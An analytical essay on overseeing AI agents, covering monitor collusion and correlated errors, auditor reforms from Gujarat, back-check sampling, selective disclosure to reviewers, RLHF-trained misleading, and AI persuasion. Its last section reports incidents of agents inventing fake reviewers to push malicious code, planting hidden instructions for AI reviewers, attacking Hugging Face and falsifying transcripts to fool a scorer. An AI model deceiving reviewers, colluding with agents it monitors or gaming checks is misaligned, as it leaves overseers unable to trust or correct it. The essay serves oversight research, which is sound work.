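Language models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far pairs of models overlap in their errors, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Errors became more alike as models became more capable, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong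 answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, and a monitor reading a long record of commands may fail in other ways. People's errors can also overlap with a model's, as they did slightly in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

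Some monitors may miss harm because they barely inspect the actions they review. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports findings from one who agrees in advance to stop monitoring. An AI monitor could similarly clear a command without opening the script that the command runs. It might skip the script to protect the agent, but a limit on its computing time is a simpler explanation.

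When an investigator finds that a monitor has cleared a harmful action, two tests can help narrow down the cause. The investigator can ask the same model, in a separate session, whether the action is dangerous. If it doesn't identify the danger there either, the miss was probably an error. The investigator can also show it the action with another company's model named as the author. If it now flags the action, inability doesn't explain the miss. Unintentional favouritism still might, since the judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured similar models. A model may also answer differently because it recognises the test.

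Clearer instructions or more computing time can fix a monitor's unintentional misses, but they are a poor remedy when the monitor recognises the harm and withholds the flag. A company that mistakes collusion for error may put the same monitor back into use.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Human auditors have had reasons to withhold bad news for much longer than AI monitors have, and a field experiment in India tested what makes them more honest. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Until the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared this arrangement with a reformed one at 473 factories over two years.

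Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a dangerous air pollutant, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% belonged.

Many auditors had probably not measured anything. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000. Some factories were far cleaner than their audits showed, so the auditors were not just adjusting every reading in their clients' favour. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than sampling the air and documenting a very low one.

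The researchers assigned about half of the factories to the reformed arrangement, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
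- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, which left about 5% of readings falsely reported. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors. But auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

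Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which Duflo and colleagues reported as a 28% drop in a later summary. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most. They also had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure or loss of electricity, for the worst offenders. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

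The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting on their own.

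A parallel experiment suggests that more inspections are not enough. The researchers' longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes doubling government inspections from about two to four a year per factory. Inspectors found more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the effect on pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any penalty, which fits the earlier point that deterrence depends on the loss as well as the chance of being caught.

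### Which remedies work on AI monitors

The Gujarat remedies change what an auditor gains from lying. It is much less clear what a monitor would gain from lying, but some of the remedies still apply to monitors because they also give the organisation better information.

A company can easily assign monitors at random, but this helps only if the monitors differ. In Gujarat, a random draw could pick an honest auditor or a corrupt one, but if every monitor runs on the same model, the company gets the same auditor each time. Using different models also lets the company compare them. If one model flags an agent far less often than the others do, the company should find out why.

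As with central payment of auditors, the team whose agents a monitor watches should not choose the monitor, set its threshold or judge its performance, because that team wants the work finished. This protects against pressure from people more than against a model's own aims. Computing power matters for a monitor as the fee does for an auditor. A monitor without enough of it to open files and check logs may, like an auditor paid 24,000 rupees, produce a plausible verdict without taking the measurements. The clustering of readings just under Gujarat's legal limit also suggests a simple check. If a monitor gives each action a danger score, the company can look for an unusual number of scores just below the level that triggers a flag, and compare them with scores from an independent model.

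Tirole's case for short relationships applies poorly to AI. If a monitor keeps no memory between cases, its relationship with each agent is already as short as possible. Any loyalty between copies would come from being alike, so replacing one copy with another wouldn't weaken it. Even among people, rotation has limits. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but false reporting was still widespread.

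Keeping the monitor and the agent apart is more useful. A company can give them separate memory and no way to contact each other, which stops them from making explicit deals. It can also withhold from the monitor the name of the model that took the action. However, the monitor may still recognise a copy of itself from its style, and separation would not remove any aims the two share.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose AI versions of several other human measures, including leniency. Competition authorities often let the first cartel member to confess go unpunished, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first AI agent to report collusion should also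 escape any penalty, and that those reporting later should get smaller benefits.

Offering leniency to the first monitor that confesses creates a race only if the colluding monitors might act differently. Two copies of one model in similar positions will probably make the same decision, so one is unlikely to report before the other. Leniency is more promising between models from different developers, provided that the penalties affect their behavior. A simple way for a monitor to report concerns about other models would still be worth having, since it would take little effort to provide and an honest model might use it without any reward. Somebody would have to verify the reports, or they would become another source of false alarms.

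Penalties have a related problem. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can alter a penalised model slightly and deploy it under a new name, and that it is hard to trace collusion to a particular part of a model or its training. Penalties are most straightforward during training, where they change the model directly. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations of pricing software in which collusion almost disappeared once the penalty was large enough. The software in those simulations could observe when prices were too high, whereas a company can penalise a monitor for withholding a flag only after somebody has found the action it cleared.

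### What back-checks can find

Back-checks carry over best because they reveal that the monitor cleared a harmful action, regardless of whether the cause was collusion, error or haste.

Suppose a monitor has cleared *m* harmful actions. The organisation re-examines a random share *q* of everything the monitor cleared, and whoever does this recognises a share *h* of the harmful actions they see. Each hidden action then has a chance *qh* of discovery. The chance that all *m* escape is (1 − *qh*)^*m*, so:

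chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *qh*)^*m*

The table assumes that the checker recognises half of the harmful actions (*h* = 50%).

| Share re-examined | 1 hidden action | 10 hidden actions | 100 hidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Sampling can therefore reveal a monitor that repeatedly withholds flags, but it will rarely catch a single withheld flag. In the first worked example, agents take ten harmful actions a day. If the monitor withheld every flag on them, a 1% sample would have a 5% chance of revealing the problem on the first day and a 39% chance within ten days. The chance would reach 95% after about 600 hidden actions. Sampling would almost certainly miss a monitor that cleared one disastrous action and made no other errors, so actions that could do irreversible damage need approval in advance.

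Sampling was well suited to Gujarat because factories pollute daily and auditors file many readings, so misreporting happened repeatedly. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, there was an 89% chance that at least one of them would be measured again.

The five reviewers could not read even a 1% sample of what the first monitor clears, but they can check the second model's dismissals themselves. The second model dismisses about 900 flags a day and passes on 108 cases, after which the reviewers have time for another 92. If they spend that time on a random sample of the dismissed flags, they re-examine about one in ten. An honest second model wrongly dismisses about one real flag a day, and reviewers who recognise half of the harmful actions they see would find one of these roughly every three weeks. If the model dismissed all nine real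 flags a day, they would find two or three a week and have a 92% chance of finding at least one in any five days. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, that chance drops to about 49%.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises each harmful action independently of the others. If all 100 hidden actions are of one kind, a checker who doesn't understand that kind will miss every one. If there is a 50% chance that the checker understands it, a 1% sample has about a 32% chance of exposing the habit instead of 39%, and no amount of sampling can raise the chance above 50%. The problem is most serious when the checker is a copy of the monitor, because *h* may be close to zero for the actions that the monitor cleared. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were useful because they measured the pollution themselves instead of rereading the auditors' reports.

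### A different or a weaker monitor

A company worried about collusion can choose a monitor less like its agents, such as an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust, or a model from another developer. Either may catch less misbehavior when there is no collusion. OpenAI's comparison of monitors gives some reason to think the loss could be significant.

Suppose a copy of the agent's model flags 90% of harmful actions if it is honest and none if it colludes, while a weaker model always flags 60%. If *c* is the chance that the copy colludes, the copy flags 90% × (1 − *c*) on average. That is more than 60% when *c* is below one-third, so a company that considers collusion unlikely might choose the copy.

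However, *c* should be the chance of collusion when the agent is deliberately doing harm. The company may think its model is very unlikely to have unintended aims. But if an agent does act on such aims, its copies probably share them, and *c* could be well above one-third in the cases where a monitor matters most. When the agent makes a mistake, a copy has no reason to collude and is the better monitor unless it has the same blind spot. The choice therefore depends on whether the company is more worried about mistakes or deliberate harm.

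A weaker monitor may not follow what a much more capable agent is doing, and the gap grows with each new agent unless the company also replaces the monitor. A model from another developer can be equally capable and is less likely to share the agent's aims, since it was trained separately. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers make highly correlated errors, so such a monitor may be less independent than it looks. The company would also have to show the other developer detailed records of its internal work, and it would know less about how that developer trained the monitor.

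Instead of choosing one monitor, developers could run both on every action and accept a flag from either, but this could lengthen the queue. If their misses were independent, an honest copy and the weaker model would together flag 96% of harmful actions, and the weaker model would still flag 60% if the copy colluded. But if each wrongly flagged a different 1% of harmless actions, the queue in the first worked example would almost double to about 2,000. Reviewers choosing at random would then open one real flag a day instead of about two.

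Economists have considered a cheaper arrangement for human auditors. Mookherjee writes that Kofman and Lawarrée extended Tirole's model in 1993 to include external auditors, who cross-check the reports of internal auditors who may be colluding with workers. A company could similarly have its strongest monitor read everything and a different developer's model re-examine a random 5% of what that monitor cleared. If the outside model recognised 60% of harmful actions and the main monitor withheld flags on ten of them a day, the outside model would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one within ten days. It would also raise about 50 false alarms a day, but reviewers in the two-stage example could read them all and still have time to back-check about 40 dismissed flags.

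## Justifications that persuade reviewers to approve

A reviewer who opens a flagged case often relies on something the agent wrote. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with a coding agent that typically finished by summarising its change, and the developers could read the summary alongside the changed code. A reviewer in the worked example has six minutes for each case, but the record of a case may cover hours of commands, so the agent's summary may be most of what the reviewer reads.

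An agent's summary can contain errors that a reviewer can find only by checking what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. This was presumably an honest mistake. An agent trying to get an action approved could mislead a reviewer without stating anything false, by choosing what to leave out.

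### How true reports can mislead a careful reviewer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of selective disclosure. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully to a judge. Here, the agent is in the prosecutor's position and the reviewer is in the judge's.

Suppose 30 of every 100 actions are safe, and the reviewer approves an action only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without further information, the reviewer refuses everything. If the agent discloses all it knows, the reviewer approves the 30 safe actions. But the agent can get more approvals by reporting only the result of a test that all 30 safe actions and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. Each action that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the reviewer approves all 60.

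| What the agent reports, per 100 actions | Approved | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Everything it knows | 30 | 0 |
| "Safe" for all 30 safe actions and 30 of the unsafe ones | 60 | 30 |
| "Safe" for every action | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the reviewer knows the agent's reporting rule and reasons correctly. In the last row, the word "safe" carries no information, so the reviewer ignores it. The agent does best when its reports are truthful often enough to be worth acting on.

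The same reasoning gives a general limit. *R* and *K* again stand for the number of harmless actions per harmful one and the cost of a miss relative to a mistaken refusal. The reviewer approves if the odds that an action is safe are at least *K* to 1. The largest share of harmful actions that the agent can get approved is then:

*x* = *R*/*K*, or 100% if *R* is larger than *K*

In the example, *R* is 3/7 and *K* is 1. In the worked example's queue, *R* is about 111. If a reviewer there has only the agent's report and treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, they would approve everything, even if the report were blank. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about 11%. When harm is rare, a little reassurance is enough to win approval, so reviewers need evidence that was not chosen by the agent.

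The model assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule and that the reviewer knows it. Real reviewers seldom know how often an agent's reassurances are true. If they trust the word "safe", an agent that uses it for every action gets all 100 approved, which is worse than any result in the table. The model also assumes that the agent knows which actions are harmful and wants them approved anyway. A similar pattern can develop without either condition, because training can reward reassuring reports.

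### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, training may reward both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence of this from two small language models. The researchers asked 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests.

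RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. With a different source of rewards, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The students accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs before RLHF and 47.9% after it. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

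Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the text. The reward model did not see the passages. The question-answering model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

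Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two question-answering setups with a newer model and the full passages. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model earning higher rewards at the expense of accuracy. They did not rerun the tests with human evaluators. They also found a milder form of the same problem in the programming task but did not test a fix. Wen and colleagues defended the design, arguing that real raters also work with limited information.

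The original figures are therefore probably too high for well-run training. Both sides' results are consistent with the narrower conclusion that training encourages persuasion when whoever gives the reward cannot see the evidence. Training on approvals from reviewers who had read only the agents' summaries would meet that condition.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In one benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common. One was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, much as the agent does in the third row of the table.

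### Models with a hidden goal

The models in these training experiments were not instructed to mislead anyone. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested what happens when a model has a hidden goal. They recruited 120 people online and asked each to choose a job candidate, an investment fund, a business strategy and the files a coding agent could access. Participants chatted with an AI model before each decision. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or give the coding agent access to their whole home folder.

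The participants' decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some of these decisions might have been the same anyway, so the model probably changed a smaller share of them.

Other participants had help from a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and could warn them privately but could not block anything. These participants' decisions matched the hidden goal 30.4% of the time. The warden reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business strategy. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not statistically significant.

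The warden also made people warier of genuine help. When the model had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. Some of these errors were mild; in the file-access conversations, for instance, people usually offered the agent a few specific files instead of refusing outright.

The warden's warnings seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, not just made them more suspicious in general. If participants without a warden had accepted 90% of genuine advice, the signal detection formulas imply that a change in their threshold large enough to explain the fall from 65.4% to 30.4% would also have cut their acceptance of genuine advice by about 25 points. The actual loss was 8.6 points. General suspicion alone could explain a loss that small if participants had accepted nearly all genuine advice to begin with.

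Even so, if only 100 of every 10,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. It would be worth having only if a successful manipulation did at least 24 times as much damage as a spoiled decision. That may well be true of access to a customer database, but probably not of routine file changes.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the human participants. The warden reduced the success rate of hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also reduced the success rate of genuine agents by 14.8 percentage points. Hidden goals succeeded 13.5% of the time with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with the strongest, a surprisingly small difference. However, no single model's decisions predicted people's decisions well, so these percentages may not apply to human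 reviewers.

In the study with people, the warden and the model it watched both came from Google's Gemini family. This gives little reassurance that similar models won't collude, because the hidden goal came from an instruction rather than from training the two models shared.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to persuade. The four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

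| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's further advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

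The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Each claim added to a long justification may therefore make it more convincing to a reviewer, whether or not the claim is true.

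In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Persuasion therefore affected what people did as well as what they said, though the stakes were small.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to protect an approval process, since an agent can act as soon as the reviewer agrees.

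### From opinions to code and logs

Some features of a reviewer's task should make persuasion harder than in these conversations. A reviewer can often check whether a command deletes a file, whereas opinions about policy have no correct answer to look up. Reviewers also know their field, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the policy (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). An agent's justification is usually a short note rather than a 14-minute conversation, although one agent argued at greater length when pressing a software maintainer over a change.

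Other differences favour the agent. Reviewers are often tired and used to approving, and they may have little time to look anything up. A specialist can also be wrong about a system that somebody else built.

The evidence closest to real review gives mixed support for optimism. In Wen and colleagues' study, students could run the programs they judged but still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones that a model wrote after RLHF. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants could inspect every step the agent took, but ten of twelve attempts at one task, comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family, ended with a wrong result. When participants in these studies mistakenly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

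Studies of software projects suggest that the way a change is presented affects whether reviewers approve it, but do not show how much. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) notes that reviewers often reject working code because nobody has explained it well enough. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), previous research found that the way agents describe their proposed changes is associated with how much reviewers engage and whether they accept them. An agent that describes its work well may also do better work, so this association does not show that the wording persuaded anyone.

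Reviewers may also treat agents' code with more care. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra discussion could reflect suspicion, or just more problems to fix. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a literature full of contradictory results, where a quick approval might reflect either confidence or a superficial review.

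A direct test would show trained reviewers the same harmful action with either a neutral description or a persuasive justification, and compare how often they catch it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for agents' commands or logs. We can reasonably expect some effect, but the percentages from studies of hiring decisions and political opinions are a poor guide to its size.

### When explanations help and when they hurt

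Justifications can also help reviewers, though research on explanations from AI systems is mixed. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI model had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation research. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and a third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

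The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors, even though some explanations for wrong answers included a statement that the answer was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when the answer was incorrect.

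*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) varied how much effort checking took and reached a more favourable result. When a task was hard to do alone and the explanation was easy to follow, people used the explanation to check the AI and accepted fewer of its mistakes. When the explanation was hard to follow, they relied on the AI more. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

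These results fit together if people weigh the cost of checking against its likely benefit. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss that a check would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if:

*qL* > *c*

An explanation can encourage checking by directing the reviewer to the relevant evidence, which lowers *c*, the time a check takes. It can also discourage checking by making the action sound safe, which lowers *q*, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of harm. Suppose a reviewer thinks an action has a 1% chance of being harmful, and that preventing the harm would be worth 1,000 minutes of work. A six-minute check is worthwhile because its expected benefit is ten minutes. If a reassuring note halves the estimated risk, the benefit falls to five minutes and the reviewer skips the check. If the note also links to the relevant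 file and cuts the check to two minutes, the check becomes worthwhile again.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states the same point as a rule for designers, who must make verifying an agent's work easier than accepting it uncritically. This is hard to do when approval takes one click. The book also warns that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that could work on long tasks.

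### Giving reviewers something other than the agent's account

A company could show reviewers the raw evidence before the justification. In the backup example, the reviewer would see the deletion command, the list of files and the employee's request, and perhaps record a provisional decision, before reading the agent's claim that the files were duplicates. The comparison by Irons and colleagues supports giving people source material, but it tested replacing an explanation with evidence, so it doesn't show whether presenting the evidence first helps. They also found preliminary signs that people need the full source when answers are complex.

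Reviewers can't read the entire record, so someone has to select the evidence they see. An agent has less influence over a keyword search than over a summary it writes, but the search can miss whatever the agent never mentioned. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that reviewers also need to know which searches returned nothing and which sources the agent did not consult.

Letting reviewers choose what to see removes the agent's main advantage in the Bayesian persuasion model. If the reviewer in the earlier example of 100 actions picks a test that passes all 30 safe actions and only 10% of the 70 unsafe ones, the reviewer approves 37 actions, seven of them unsafe. When the agent picked the test, 30 of the approved actions were unsafe. A hurried reviewer may not know which test to choose, so the organisation could decide in advance what reviewers see for each type of action.

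There is little experimental support for this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work to twelve people. Participants found the most errors with a display that set out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. In a further study with twelve people, an interface based on these findings helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. With the new interface, participants who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

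An independent model could summarise the record or point out reasons to refuse. The warden experiment is the best evidence for this approach, since it measured real people's decisions and found a large effect. The warden could stay silent when it found no problem. In the worked example, reviewers open 200 cases a day, and about 198 are harmless. A model instructed to argue against every action would object to those as well, and the reviewers would probably learn to ignore it.

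Researchers have also proposed debates in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. A well-informed opponent can reveal what an agent leaves out, but Wen and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. The opponent should work from the record instead of the agent's account, because AI graders can also be swayed by wording, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?*

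Companies can also require agents to make claims that software can check. If an agent says the backups are duplicates, a program can compare the files and show the reviewer the result. If the agent can't point to a second copy, the reviewer can treat that as a reason to refuse. Software checks spare reviewers from judging accuracy themselves, which participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could not do. The researchers used an automated process to extract and check the claims, but they did not test whether showing participants the results would have protected them.

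Limiting the length of justifications might also help, since the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write short, slow messages. However, the experiment changed length and speed together, so the effect of length alone is unclear, and a short justification can still be false.

Even if the company checks every claim, an agent that decides which claims to make can still leave out important facts. For example, the backups might have exact duplicates, but on a disk that another agent is about to erase. The company would make omissions harder by using a fixed form to ask where the other copy is, when somebody last restored files from it and what else is due to change there. For code, the company should also keep some tests that the agent has not seen. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the model was trained to pass two simple tests, and some of its faulty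 programs passed every test that the students wrote.

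## What AI agents have been observed to do

Persuasion is the only one of the three routes with a well-documented case, outside the laboratory, of an agent taking it unprompted. The case comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. In the accounts cited here, no agent deliberately flooded reviewers with false alarms, and no monitor in real use colluded with the agent it was watching.

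### An attempt to deceive a maintainer

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI made 122 test runs with seven models to measure how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
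| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs included such an action, but the nine cases were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions trace back to a single agent's sustained effort.

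In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Excerpts that Willison published from AISI's technical report indicate that the agent mistook the project for part of the exercise. It presented the code as an ordinary bug fix and invented several people to support it. One posed as an independent reviewer who had checked the change, and others emailed the project's maintainers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the agent planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might review the change.

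A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent publicly denied this, and the reviewer it had invented backed up the denial. The agent then replaced the code with another malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

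The maintainer was much like a reviewer who approves an agent's actions in advance, since the code could not affect the project's users until a person accepted it. But the maintainer was not involved in the test and saw only what the agent chose to post. A company's own reviewer could look up the agent's other actions and would be harder to fool with invented colleagues.

AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents in this incident open internet access, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In some runs it had also given the agent the wrong instructions by mistake, so that the task seemed to have no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to.

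It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the people were real. According to iTnews, it reasoned at one point that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. An agent that believed this might not deceive someone it recognised as an outsider, but it could make the same mistake about a company's reviewers.

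When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it said it intended to work on an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They had not yet settled the review's scope, and the accounts cited here contain no findings from it. AISI has since examined Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and tested eight recent models for unsanctioned actions during cyber evaluations.

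### A public attack on a reviewer

An earlier case involved pressure rather than false identities. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a proposed change from an account called MJ Rathbun that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The change was a minor performance improvement, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it was harmful. By the next day, according to Mossdorf's *WTF*, a hostile blog post had accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and claimed that he rejected the code only because an AI agent wrote it. Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change, in an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026).

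The public post shows that Shambaugh was attacked, but it is less certain that the agent acted on its own. Willison took the account's reply to the refusal, which linked to the post, as a sign of autonomy. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers more cautiously to an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Shambaugh did not know who owned the agent. Its owner could have requested or written the post, and, unlike at OpenAI, no outside investigators had access to the agent's records. The case is therefore weaker evidence of unprompted behaviour than AISI's.

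A public attack on a reviewer can affect their later decisions. A reviewer who expects a personal attack after every refusal has a reason to refuse less often, even if they recognise harm as well as before.

### Agents that cooperated without permission

About two weeks before AISI's incident, a much larger group of agents worked together without permission at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. It later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate.

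*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a system for storing software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

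Much of this began with tasks that could not be solved. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to break into through the specified flaw. The agents worked out how to calculate the secret data without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their steps and reject an answer obtained that way. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answer.

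At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified steps. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents always gave fooling the scorer, not people, as their reason. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding human detection.

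The clearest exception was an agent that sent a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a title and description that made it look like routine diagnostics. This kind of false justification could mislead a reviewer, though this one was not addressed to anyone responsible for overseeing the agent.

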